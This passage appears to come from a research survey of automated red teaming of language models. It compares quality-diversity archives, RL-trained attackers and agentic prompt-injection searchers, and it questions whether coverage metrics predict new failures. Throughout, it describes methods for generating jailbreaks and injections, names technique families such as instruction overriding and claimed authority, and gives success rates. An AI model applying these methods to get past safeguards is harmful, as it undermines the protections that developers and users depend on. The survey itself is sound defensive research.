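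*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a persona to each mutation in RainbowPlus, so that the mutator writes as, for example, a political strategist or a yoga instructor. The best persona, a historical revisionist, raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 11% to 28% but lowered diversity, measured as one minus Self-BLEU, from 0.61 to 0.51. Personas of ordinary users, generated to suit each prompt, raised both baseline figures slightly, to 15% and 0.67. Because the descriptors stayed the same, personas vary the attacks within cells without adding cells.

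*T-MAP* (2026) keeps the grid of risk categories and attack styles but attacks agents that use tools. It searches for prompts that make the agent carry out a harmful sequence of actions, rather than only give a harmful reply.

### Training attackers to reach named cells

Rainbow Teaming and its successors improve individual prompts. Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT), whose grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles came up in the comparison of diversity metrics, trains the models that write the prompts. Wang and colleagues first teach an attacker from existing prompts, telling it which cell each one belongs to. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the attacker tries to reach a named cell and gets a reward for succeeding. For a prompt $x$, risk category $c$ and style $s$, the reward is

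$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; u(x,y)\,\big],$$

where $y$ is the target's response, $u$ is a judge's probability that the exchange is unsafe, and the other two factors are the probabilities that the attack belongs to the requested category and style. Suppose the request is for a privacy violation using slang, and the three values are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is then about 0.50. If the attacker falls back on a familiar role-play, the response may be just as harmful, but a style probability of 0.05 would reduce the reward to 0.04.

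QDRT trains four attackers and divides the 11 styles among them. It splits the grid by style because an attacker can usually transfer a style from one kind of harm to another. Every 400 training steps, QDRT assigns styles to the attackers in turn, giving each the unassigned style it produces most often. It also stores each cell's successful prompts separately and reuses them in training.

In the table below, the first figure is coverage and the second is total quality, which can't exceed 154. The two rows for supervised training show attackers before any reinforcement learning. REINFORCE rewards only success, and GFlowNets also encourage distance between embeddings. Ruby Teaming is a version of Rainbow Teaming that stores earlier successes.

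| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| Ruby Teaming | 58%, 45.5 | 82%, 74.8 | 54%, 64.6 |
| Supervised training, no cell named | 60%, 52.2 | 69%, 51.9 | 73%, 80.0 |
| Supervised training, cell named | 75%, 64.0 | 83%, 66.3 | 82%, 101.1 |
| REINFORCE | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| GFlowNets | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
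| QDRT | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

QDRT's lead over GFlowNets in total quality comes mainly from filling more cells. Dividing total quality by the number of filled cells gives 0.62 to 0.86 for QDRT and 0.67 to 0.82 for GFlowNets, so the two methods' attacks are about equally harmful in a typical filled cell.

Much of the gain in coverage seems to come from telling the attacker which cell to aim for. Naming the cell during supervised training raised coverage by 9 to 15 percentage points and was enough to match or beat GFlowNets on all three targets. The evidence for specialisation is weaker. On Gemma-2-9B, coverage was 96% with two attackers and 98% with four or eight, and Wang and colleagues don't include a one-attacker setup in that comparison.

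The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is less fair. Rainbow Teaming started from raw benchmark prompts, which filled 11% to 13% of the cells, while the trained attackers learned from an augmented set that filled 32% to 37%. Wang and colleagues also used judge models to decide which cell each prompt belonged to. Rainbow Teaming normally assigns each prompt to the cell the mutator was asked to target, which would probably have given higher coverage for the same prompts.

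### Species instead of a grid

A search can also encourage variety without named cells. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) group similar prompts into "species" as the search runs. The search picks parent prompts within or across species, depending on its recent progress, and stops using any species that hasn't improved for seven generations.

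They compared two measures of similarity between prompts. The first is the distance between sentence embeddings. The second uses a model that predicts whether one text implies another, and treats two prompts as similar if each seems to imply the other. They combined each measure with two ways of grouping prompts into species. The leader-follower method adds a prompt to a species if it is close enough to that species' highest-scoring prompt. Incremental DBSCAN links neighbouring prompts into chains and updates the groups as new prompts arrive.

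On a fixed collection of 3,139 prompts, embeddings with DBSCAN produced 167 species, and only 1.7% of the grouped prompts were off-topic for their species. Implication with DBSCAN produced ten species, and 80.6% of the grouped prompts were off-topic. One of the ten species held 96% of the grouped prompts. The difference comes from chaining, in which prompts A and C join the same species because both are close to B, even if A and C have nothing in common. A few misleading links between topics can therefore merge most of the collection into one species.

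Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times against Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, with 2,000 prompts per run and the same 50 starting prompts. A moderation model scored how far each response helped with illicit activity, and the score was reduced by 15% for refusals. They also ran a search without species.

| Search | Median score of the best 50 prompts | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|
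| Embeddings, DBSCAN | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication, DBSCAN | 0.80 | 2 |
| Embeddings, leader-follower | 0.69 | 89 |
| Implication, leader-follower | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| No species | 0.60 | none |

All four searches with species had higher medians than the one without, which is mildly encouraging, but ten runs are too few to be conclusive. Even the difference between DBSCAN and leader-follower is uncertain. The 95% interval for DBSCAN's advantage in mean score is −0.113 to 0.215 with embeddings and −0.004 to 0.315 with implication, so both intervals include zero.

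Species didn't preserve variety among the best attacks. The average distance between the top 50 prompts fell during the search in every configuration, and neither way of forming species consistently slowed the decline. The number of species was also a poor guide to performance, since a search with a median of two species tied for the best score.

Species did affect where the strong attacks came from. Across the ten runs with embeddings and DBSCAN, 21 species had a best score of at least 0.9, and they came from 20 different starting topics. With implication and DBSCAN, 70 ungrouped prompts scored that high, but they came from only seven topics, and 34 descended from a single starting prompt about attacking databases. A developer would learn more from the first search, although the two have the same median score. Because this comparison counts topics, it doesn't show that either search found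 more techniques.

### Can a search learn its own cells?

The study of species is one of the closest attempts in red teaming to learn cells from embeddings. Zymet and colleagues used clustering only to analyse their successful attacks, and Munshi and colleagues used embeddings to blend two prompts but kept a hand-written grid. RACC's clusters of hidden states could serve as cells, though its experiments used them only to score or select existing prompts.

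Researchers outside red teaming have used clusters as archive cells. An ordinary grid is impractical for embeddings because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten intervals on each of 64 directions would give $10^{64}$ cells. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (2016) avoids this by running k-means on a sample of solutions and using the resulting clusters as cells. If the sample consists of attack prompts, archive coverage is calculated the same way as cluster coverage, with the sample as the reference set. *ACES* (2023), which generates programming puzzles with a language model, includes a baseline of this type. The baseline adds random noise to the embeddings of known puzzles to create 40,000 points, then groups them into 10,000 cells.

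Clusters fixed in advance work badly if the sample used to form them doesn't match what the search can produce, since all the solutions the search finds may fall into a few cells. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) therefore lets the archive grow as solutions arrive, using 2,560-dimensional embeddings from a vision model.

Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, let the search learn its own descriptors. Their method, AURORA, trains an encoder to compress a simulated robot's sensor data into a few numbers, then keeps solutions whose numbers differ enough from those already stored. It performed about as well as searches with hand-written descriptors and found behaviours that were new in more respects, because hand-written descriptors can leave out differences between behaviours.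 For example, if the descriptor is the final position of an object that a robot pushes, the search does not select for different routes to the same place. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) also found only a very small loss in performance when AURORA replaced hand-written descriptors.

This is encouraging for red teaming, where the most valuable discoveries may be techniques that nobody has named. But a robot's sensors record what it did, while ordinary sentence embeddings mostly reflect a prompt's subject. A search using cells learned from those embeddings would therefore tend to reward new topics rather than new techniques.

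Learned cells also change when the encoder is retrained. AURORA retrains its encoder after 10, 30, 60, 100 and 150 iterations, and so on, and recalculates every descriptor each time. The learned space can also differ between two runs of the same experiment. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) describes a similar problem with niches that emerge during a search, and gives MAP-Elites' fixed cells as one reason to prefer it. Coverage measured one week may therefore not be comparable with coverage measured the next. If retraining merges two cells in an archive that keeps one prompt per cell, the search deletes the lower-scoring prompt, even if it was the only example of its technique.

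A learned cell may also have no clear meaning, which makes it harder to fill and harder for readers to interpret. Rainbow Teaming and QDRT fill a cell by describing it in words to a language model, but a cluster centre is only a list of numbers. A tester could show the mutator some prompts from nearby cells, or have a model label the clusters and work from the labels, as the Qwen Team did with sparse autoencoder features. As a compromise, the tester could search with learned cells but report results on a fixed, readable grid.

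### The designer chooses the denominator

Archive coverage counts only the cells the designer included. QDRT's 98% coverage means the search reached nearly every combination of the 14 harms and 11 styles on its list. One of those styles is a straightforward request, so 14 of the 154 cells require no attack technique.

QDRT's instructions narrow the search further by limiting its attackers to one-line questions without special characters. This rules out long role-plays, many encodings and attacks spread over several messages, but none of these omissions lowers the coverage score. Munshi and colleagues also test only single messages, and their two descriptors don't distinguish between kinds of harm, so a search could fill their whole grid with requests about fraud.

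Adding an "other" category to each descriptor would help if someone read the prompts collected there. But MAP-Elites would keep only the best prompt in each "other" cell, so two unrelated new techniques aimed at the same harm would compete for one place. Keeping many prompts in those cells, as RainbowPlus does, would be better.

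## Do trained and agentic attackers find more kinds of failure or repeat what works?

A quality-diversity archive preserves variety by reserving a cell for each kind of attack. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning has no such mechanism unless its designers add one. Training makes the model far more effective, but can also lead it to repeat similar attacks. Agentic attackers, which plan a series of tests and read the results, must also choose between reusing an attack that worked and trying something new.

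### Why rewarding success narrows an attacker

Suppose an attacker uses two techniques equally often. The first succeeds 40% of the time and the second 20%. As a simplification, suppose each training update multiplies a technique's share of attempts by its success rate and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. After five updates, the first technique accounts for 97% of attempts. The second still succeeds 20% of the time it is used, but it produces only about one in 65 successes. If the attacker never tries a technique, that technique's share stays at zero, even if it would succeed every time.

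Real training methods are more complicated but have the same tendency. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the attacker writes a group of attacks for the same harmful request, and training compares their outcomes. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, each success gets a score of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes high-scoring attacks more likely. The four successes get the same score whether they use four techniques or one.

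Damianakis and Psounis list several prompt-injection attackers that tend to repeat a few kinds of attack. RL-Hammer, which uses reinforcement learning, tends to settle on one pattern. PIMiner builds a library of seven strategies, but two of them supply about 80% of the examples it shows its attacker model.

Narrow attacks are also poor training data for defences. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment that added a trained attacker's prompts to a model's safety training. The prompts clustered on two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

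### Diversity fell in three training runs

Chris Tava measured the narrowing in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, a reproduction of a result by Bullwinkel and colleagues. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each round, Tava updated the attacker twice with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, then trained the target on some of the successful attacks paired with refusals. The attacker's instructions described no strategies, so it had to find its own.

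After every attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it had not trained on. For each request $b$, let $d_b(u)$ be the mean cosine distance between the embeddings of the valid attacks after $u$ updates. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares these distances with those of the untrained attacker:

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

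An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. Because ADR compares only attacks on the same request, the attacker can't raise it by changing the subject.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR early in training | 1.41 | 1.66 | 1.01 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ADR after 24 updates, matched for length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
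| Requests broken at the first attempt, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests broken at the first attempt, after 24 updates | 73% | 58% | 81% |

All three attackers lost more than a third of their spread while becoming much more successful against the original, untrained target. In two runs, diversity rose before it fell. In the first run, ADR stayed above 1 for eight updates, so a team that checked only early in training would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

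Part of the decline may come from the attacks getting longer. By the end, the average attack was 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as at the start, and even before training, longer attacks tended to have embeddings that were closer together. Comparing attacks of similar length gives a smaller decline, to about 0.70. This comparison is rough because most of the later attacks in two of the runs fell into the longest of three length bands.

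Tava also stopped training, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that diversity had fallen below the 0.75 threshold in all three runs. Stopping at that point makes the confidence intervals look better than they should. The experiment had no comparison group with a fixed target or a diversity reward, so it doesn't show which part of the setup caused the decline.

### A smaller spread can include more techniques

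ADR measures distances between texts, so a fall in ADR doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker found fewer kinds of failure. Tava assigned each successful attack to the nearest of seven families of technique, such as role-play or hypothetical framing (presenting the request as fiction or a thought experiment). The first and third runs had almost the same ADR, but hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes at the end of the first run and only 32% in the third, where three other families each contributed at least 17%.

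The untrained attackers succeeded only 20 times across all three runs, using three families. The table shows how the mix changed during training.

| Family | Untrained | First three updates | Last three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 0% | 14.4% | 63.2% |
| Changing the output format | 65.0% | 53.2% | 15.7% |
| Overriding instructions | 30.0% | 16.8% | 7.7% |
| Harmless-looking context | 0% | 10.4% | 11.1% |
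| Role-play | 0% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Obfuscation | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Claimed authority | 0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Number of successes | 20 | 541 | 5,616 |

The untrained attackers' 20 successes fell into three families. Based on these shares, a random sample of the same size would contain about 4.6 families on average in the first three updates and 4.1 in the last three. On this rough count, training first increased the number of working techniques and then slightly reduced it, though not to its starting level.

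The count is imperfect because the untrained successes came from different requests, and pooling the runs can hide narrowing within each one. An automated encoder assigned the families, and nobody checked its labels by hand. But the calculation shows why a team shouldn't use ADR to measure how many kinds of failure an attacker finds, since an untrained attacker can write varied attacks that nearly all fail.

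### Rewarding novelty

Curiosity-driven red teaming, introduced by Hong and colleagues in 2024, adds a reward for novelty. If $u(x,y)$ is a classifier's score for how unsafe the target's response $y$ to prompt $x$ is, the main terms of the reward are

$$R = \beta_u\, u(x,y) + \beta_s N_{\text{sem}}(x) + \beta_w N_{\text{word}}(x).$$

$N_{\text{sem}}$ is higher when the prompt's embedding is far from those of earlier prompts, and $N_{\text{word}}$ is higher when the prompt shares few phrases with them. The weights $\beta$ are fixed. Other terms encourage randomness, penalise gibberish and keep the attacker close to its original model.

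Zhao and colleagues identify a second weakness in this approach, besides the repetition that average distance allows. The attacker's reward keeps rising as responses become more extreme, even after they are clearly unsafe. This pushes the attacker towards the few highest-scoring prompts and towards exploiting errors in the classifier.

*DiveR-CT* therefore treats harmfulness as a requirement to meet and maximises only the other terms:

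$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\big[\beta_s N_{\text{sem}} + \beta_w N_{\text{word}} + \dots\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[u(x,y)] \ge d.$$

Once the average score reaches the threshold $d$, the attacker gains nothing by raising a response's score from 0.83 to 0.96, but it can still gain by writing something new. Training increases the weight on harmfulness when the average score is below $d$ and decreases it when the average is above $d$. A tester can target a higher or lower success rate by changing $d$.

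Zhao and colleagues report that *DiveR-CT* did better than earlier methods on various diversity metrics at several levels of attack success. Models trained on its attacks also became more resistant. Against Llama models with stronger safety training, curiosity-driven red teaming's success rate dropped sharply because its fixed weights couldn't adapt to the harder target. Both methods reward distance between texts rather than new techniques.

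### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) change the goal of training instead of adding a novelty reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the attacker with the highest average reward, which may use only one kind of attack. A GFlowNet tries to generate each prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$P(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'} R(x')}.$$

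In the example with two techniques, suppose each has the same number of possible prompts and their average rewards are 0.4 and 0.2. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would use the first technique two thirds of the time and the second one third. It would keep using the weaker technique however long training continued.

The best evidence for this approach is in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, where GFlowNets filled more cells than REINFORCE and had higher total quality on all three targets. Their attacks were therefore more varied and no less effective overall.

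Sampling in proportion to reward preserves the kinds of attack the model already produces, but doesn't ensure that it finds new ones. Zhao and colleagues call this a "chicken and egg" problem. They note that the original GFlowNet method started with 3,003 toxic prompts from existing collections, which gave it examples of successful attacks. If a technique is absent from the starting prompts and the model never produces it, the model gets no reward for that technique and can't learn how often to use it.

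### STAR recombines known strategies

In *STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) separate inventing strategies from writing prompts. One model writes short descriptions of jailbreak strategies, and a second turns a description and a harmful question into an attack. The method searches for new strategies in the hidden states of the first model, Qwen3-4B. It doesn't use the target's hidden states, so it also works on closed models.

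Liu and colleagues start with 100 known strategies. For each one, they find a vector that makes Qwen3-4B describe that strategy when they add it to the model's hidden states. They then use PCA to find the main directions $c_i$ in which these vectors vary, and combine the directions at random:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \mu + \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda_i).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector, and the weight $w_i$ varies more for directions in which the known strategies differ more. Adding $v_{\text{new}}$ to the hidden states makes the model describe what may be a new strategy.

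*STAR* compared 500 of its strategies with 500 from AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that builds strategies in text. The mean cosine distance between strategies was 0.51 for *STAR* and 0.32 for AutoDAN-Turbo. HDBSCAN produced 198 clusters for *STAR* and 84 for AutoDAN-Turbo, counting each outlier as a cluster. The difference was much smaller on a grid over the embedding space, where *STAR* occupied 17.8% of the cells and AutoDAN-Turbo 15.9%.

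*STAR* was also more successful. When each method used its five most effective strategies or prompts, *STAR*'s attack success rate on Llama-2-7B was 77%, compared with 45% for AutoDAN-Turbo. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 89%, compared with 86% for GPTFuzz, the best alternative. With five *STAR* strategies chosen at random, the rate was 75% on Llama-2-7B and 76% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on only a few strategies.

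However, Liu and colleagues measured diversity across all 500 descriptions, whether or not the strategies worked. The reward for the model that writes the prompts also depends mainly on how harmful the target's response is, so the model could repeat one style of attack while the descriptions stay varied. A better test of breadth would count the strategies that succeed and check that each prompt follows its strategy.

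The starting strategies also limit what the method can find. With 20 of them instead of 100, the mean distance fell from 0.50 to 0.18, close to the 0.16 from asking Qwen3-4B for strategies. The ASR hardly changed (76% against 77%), so it did not reflect the loss in diversity. When a language model compared the descriptions with the starting strategies, some appeared to be new, but every vector is a combination of directions found in the original set.

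Liu and colleagues then used GPTFuzzer to rewrite *STAR*'s strategies repeatedly, keeping changes that worked. This hybrid had a higher ASR than either method alone, but its strategies were less diverse than *STAR*'s. Evidently, selecting for success can narrow even a varied starting set.

### ASPIRE separates exploring from exploiting

He and colleagues use separate agents to search for new vulnerabilities and to follow up on known ones. *ASPIRE* first studies the target's tools and draws a graph of how planted text might spread, for example from a calendar entry to an email the target sends. During testing, it records which routes work, which are blocked and which it has tested enough.

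The explore expert uses the graph to propose tests of consequences and routes that have received little attention. The exploit expert repeats and extends tests that worked or nearly worked. Each expert chooses only a consequence, an injection method and a place to plant the text, and another component writes the injection. This keeps the search from repeatedly rewording one attack.

| Version of *ASPIRE* | Attack success rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
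|---|---|---|
| Exploit expert only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore expert only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both experts | 52.4% | 96 |

Using the exploration and exploitation experts together gave the best result on both measures. The combination found four times as many vulnerabilities as exploitation alone and about a fifth more than exploration alone.

The difference is partly due to how He and colleagues set up the experiment. The exploit-only version could use only candidates from the initial study of the target, so it had little chance to find anything else. Each expert proposes up to eight tests per round. If removing one expert halved the number of tests, that would explain some of the drop from 96 vulnerabilities to 81 or 24.

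The 96 vulnerabilities may also be fewer than 96 kinds of failure. *ASPIRE* counts each combination of consequence, method and place separately, so the same trick in an email and a calendar entry counts twice, even though one repair might remove both. The count is still a better guide than ASR to how many routes into the agent a developer needs to check.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler record for a similar purpose. The system tests personal assistants that keep instructions and memories in files between sessions. Li, Hu and colleagues observe that an unguided language model tends to write attacks for a few familiar pairs of risk and strategy. They therefore count the attacks collected so far for each pair, summarise the recurring patterns, and tell the model to favour neglected pairs and avoid those patterns.

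The system crosses nine risks with 12 strategies, giving 108 pairs. One kind of test tries to plant malicious text in the assistant's files, and the other checks what the assistant does once the text is there. Within the first 500 successful attacks, the system covered more than 65 pairs for the first kind and more than 95 for the second, and each success cost at most $0.10 to generate. These figures cover only the guided version, so they don't show how much the record of past attacks contributed.

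### AutoPI gives up some success for breadth

*ASPIRE* lets its experts decide what to explore, whereas AutoPI, by Damianakis and Psounis, works through a fixed list. AutoPI first tries the benchmark's own injection, if it has one. An attacker model then writes an injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques in PIAtlas. If an injection fails, a judge diagnoses why, and the attacker model tries up to three variants that use the same sub-technique. In each scenario, the search stops at the first success or after 529 attempts.

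The table compares attackers on AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Technique coverage comes from long runs, while the success rates compare the attackers at roughly equal compute, including any used for training. Because AutoDojo ran on only three of the four groups of scenarios, the table also gives success rates for those three.

| Attacker | Techniques with a success | Scenarios broken, all groups | Scenarios broken, three groups | GPU-seconds per attempt |
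|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 31 of 34 | 42.9% | 73.6% | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, basic sweep | 26 of 34 | 24.4% | 50.8% | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed injection | 20 of 34 | 68.2% | 86.9% | 0.6 |
| PIMiner | 22 of 34 | 57.3% | 81.7% | 14.5 |
| CtH | 21 of 34 | 84.1% | 96.9% | at least 4.7 |
| AutoDojo | 21 of 34 | not run | 62.2% | 2.9 |

The full search succeeded with 91% of the techniques, compared with at most 65% for the three rival attackers. CtH, which uses reinforcement learning, succeeded in about twice as many scenarios but repeated techniques much more. Over 99% of its successful attacks used a claim of authority, and a similar share presented the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task.

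The two AutoPI strategies use the same training and attacker model, but they still show a trade-off between breaking more scenarios and finding more techniques. With 529 attempts each, rewriting the fixed injection broke 67.0% of scenarios and the full search broke 42.9%. But 99% of the successful rewrites kept at least one technique from the original injection. The successful rewrites used 20 techniques in total, all of which appeared within the first 100 attempts, so later attempts broke more scenarios without adding techniques. The full search had found 24 techniques by then and 31 by the end.

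Three techniques appeared only in the other methods' successful attacks, and six appeared only in AutoPI's. AutoPI stops at its first success and tries techniques in a fixed order, so it may never test some that would have worked. Together, the two AutoPI strategies succeeded in 70.6% of scenarios and covered 32 techniques, at 1.75 times the cost of the full search.

AutoPI uses little compute per attempt because its attacker model writes only a short line each time. The full search used about 96 GPU-hours, compared with more than 220 for PIMiner and at least 141 for CtH with training included. But it ran the target 305,400 times, against about 39,700 for PIMiner and 94,900 for CtH. The GPU figures exclude fees for hosted models, so a tester who pays for every call to the target could pay more to use AutoPI.

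Too few attacks succeeded on Claude Haiku 5.5, a more resistant target, to establish a difference between the methods. The full search broke six of 97 scenarios, PIMiner and CtH each broke five, and the benchmark's fixed injection alone broke four. AutoPI covered nine techniques, compared with seven for CtH and four for PIMiner, but one or two different successes could change that order.

### What OpenAI and Google report

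OpenAI's earlier plan was to combine human and automated red teaming. According to its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, people can help find diverse problems and attacks, and automation can help produce examples at a larger scale.

OpenAI's newer system also tries to automate the search for novel attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to discover new prompt injections through self-play, in which attacker and defender models train against each other. OpenAI used the agent to train GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues call the company's most robust model against prompt injection to date.

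Damianakis and Psounis report that the attacker in the GPT-Red paper collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when it trained against only one defender. They add that OpenAI requires its red-teaming model not to settle on a single style, but judges diversity by inspection.

The evidence on self-play is mixed. In principle, a defender that learns to resist one technique forces the attacker to find another. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one model in both roles and reports a 17.80% increase in an embedding-based measure of attack diversity. But the defender in Tava's experiment also kept learning, and diversity still fell. The two studies differ in models, training and measurement, so they don't directly contradict each other, but Tava's result shows that a changing defender isn't always enough to keep an attacker diverse.

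According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* describes a red-teaming system that earns rewards for fundamentally different manipulation techniques rather than new wordings. Such a reward is closer to what a developer needs than one for embedding distance, if the system can reliably recognise a different technique. Damianakis and Psounis also note that Google hasn't published how it divides strategies or any coverage figures, so outsiders can't check how many techniques the system found or compare it with AutoPI.

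## Does coverage predict the discovery of new failures?

A study of coverage can test at least three different claims:

- Test sets with higher coverage contain more successful attacks.
- Among test sets of equal size, those with higher coverage reveal more kinds of failure.
- Test sets with higher coverage reveal more kinds of failure that nobody had found before.

Only the last claim is about discovery, and evidence for the other two doesn't establish it. A team can have higher coverage and find more kinds of failure without finding a new one. Suppose two teams each run 200 prompts against the same model. The first reaches 15 clusters and has 20 successes, which fall into six kinds of failure, all already known. The second reaches eight clusters and has 60 successes, which fall into four kinds, one of them previously unrecorded.

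A developer could use coverage to guide the search for new failures or to decide when to stop searching. If coverage is a good guide, a team should find more new failures as it raises its coverage. If high coverage is a good reason to stop, other people should find few new failures after the team has reached it.

No study of language models appears to have tested either use directly. Researchers have studied the question longest in smaller neural networks, mostly image classifiers.

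### Neuron coverage began as an analogy with code

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage because code coverage doesn't work for neural networks. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. If $a_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, and $t$ is a threshold that the tester chooses, the neuron coverage of a test set $T$ is

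$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{\text{number of neurons with } a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T}{\text{total number of neurons}}.$$

They illustrate the idea with an imaginary network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. An ordinary test may contain no clowns with red noses, so nobody would learn that the network mistakes them for cars.

Neuron coverage wouldn't reveal this gap. An ordinary face and a red car together activate the nose neuron and the red neuron, so the test already counts both as covered. Cluster coverage has the same limitation, because a test can reach a role-play cluster and an encoding cluster without including any prompt that combines the two.

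*DeepXplore* found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including a driving network that steered into a guardrail when an image was slightly darker. Its inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage, on average, than the same number of random inputs. But the program searched for inputs that both activated new neurons and made several similar networks disagree. Disagreement is direct evidence of an error, so the results don't show how much coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues expected coverage to keep the search from finding the same fault repeatedly, and they acknowledged that high coverage alone may not expose many errors.

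Another problem is that ordinary data can reach very high neuron coverage. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured the neuron coverage of standard test sets on five networks. At a threshold of zero, coverage was between 68% and 100%. ResNet20's coverage fell from 100% at a threshold of zero to 14% at 0.75. A tester could therefore make the same test set look complete or sparse by changing the threshold.

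Later criteria are harder to satisfy. Some divide each neuron's usual output range into sections and count the sections reached. Others count neurons whose output goes outside the range seen in training, or neurons that are among the most active in their layer. RACC's criteria for single directions resemble several of these but use safety directions instead of neurons.

### Coverage and faults in image classifiers

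*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, compared coverage criteria with the number of faults that a test reveals. The experiments used six pairings of four image datasets and five networks.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped each network's wrong predictions into faults. They represented each misclassified image by 512 features from VGG-16, a separate image network, plus the correct label and the label the tested network chose. They then compressed these vectors, clustered them with HDBSCAN and counted each cluster as one fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per pairing.

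They also checked whether the clusters corresponded to separate faults. For each of the ten largest clusters in two networks, they retrained the network on its original data plus 85% of the images in the cluster. One network then classified 67% of the cluster's remaining images correctly, compared with 28% of the images in other clusters. For the other network, the figures were 69% and 30%. The clusters are therefore fairly close to what a developer needs, which is groups of failures that one repair would fix. The improvement on images in other clusters suggests that the clusters don't fully separate the faults, although retraining on any data may change some of a network's errors.

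For the main experiment, they drew 60 random subsets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and calculated the Spearman correlation between each metric and the number of faults a subset revealed. This correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Six pairings and five sizes give 30 settings for each metric.

| Metric | Settings with a significant positive correlation |
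|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 of 30 |
| Sections of each neuron's range | 5 of 30 |
| Most active neurons in each layer | 4 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, by likelihood | 3 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Outputs above or below the training range | 2 of 30 |
| Outputs above the training range | 2 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, by distance | 0 of 30 |

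Surprise coverage sorts inputs into levels by how unusual their activations are compared with the training data, and counts the levels that a test reaches.

The seven coverage criteria had a significant positive correlation with faults in 18 of 210 settings. Chance alone would produce about five, so the criteria are a little better than chance but far too unreliable to guide a test. In four of the six pairings, correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.29 for neuron coverage and from 0.25 to 0.39 for geometric diversity.

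Even geometric diversity is only a modest predictor, because a correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in the rankings. The negative result for coverage does not rule out a weak relationship, because with 60 subsets a correlation must be about 0.25 to count as significant.

Diversity and coverage also did not predict the raw number of wrong predictions in preliminary experiments. Geometric diversity therefore tracked the number of faults but not the number of failures. A study that measured only the error rate would have missed the value of geometric diversity, which is a good reason not to judge red-teaming coverage by attack success rate.

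### The closest test of cluster coverage

The result for geometric diversity could be partly circular, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues used VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to define the faults. Images far apart in that feature space raise the diversity score and are also more likely to fall into different fault clusters.

To check for this, they clustered the whole test set, including the images that the network classified correctly, and counted the clusters that each subset reached. This count is representational coverage in all but name. They compared it with the number of faults for two networks and four subset sizes:

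| Subset size | 12-layer network, Cifar-10 | LeNet-5, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | −0.27 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 300 | −0.04 | −0.00 |
| 400 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

The only significant correlation was negative, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues concluded that the shared features didn't explain their main result. The check doesn't fully settle that question, because geometric diversity depends on the distances between images, not on how many clusters they fall into.

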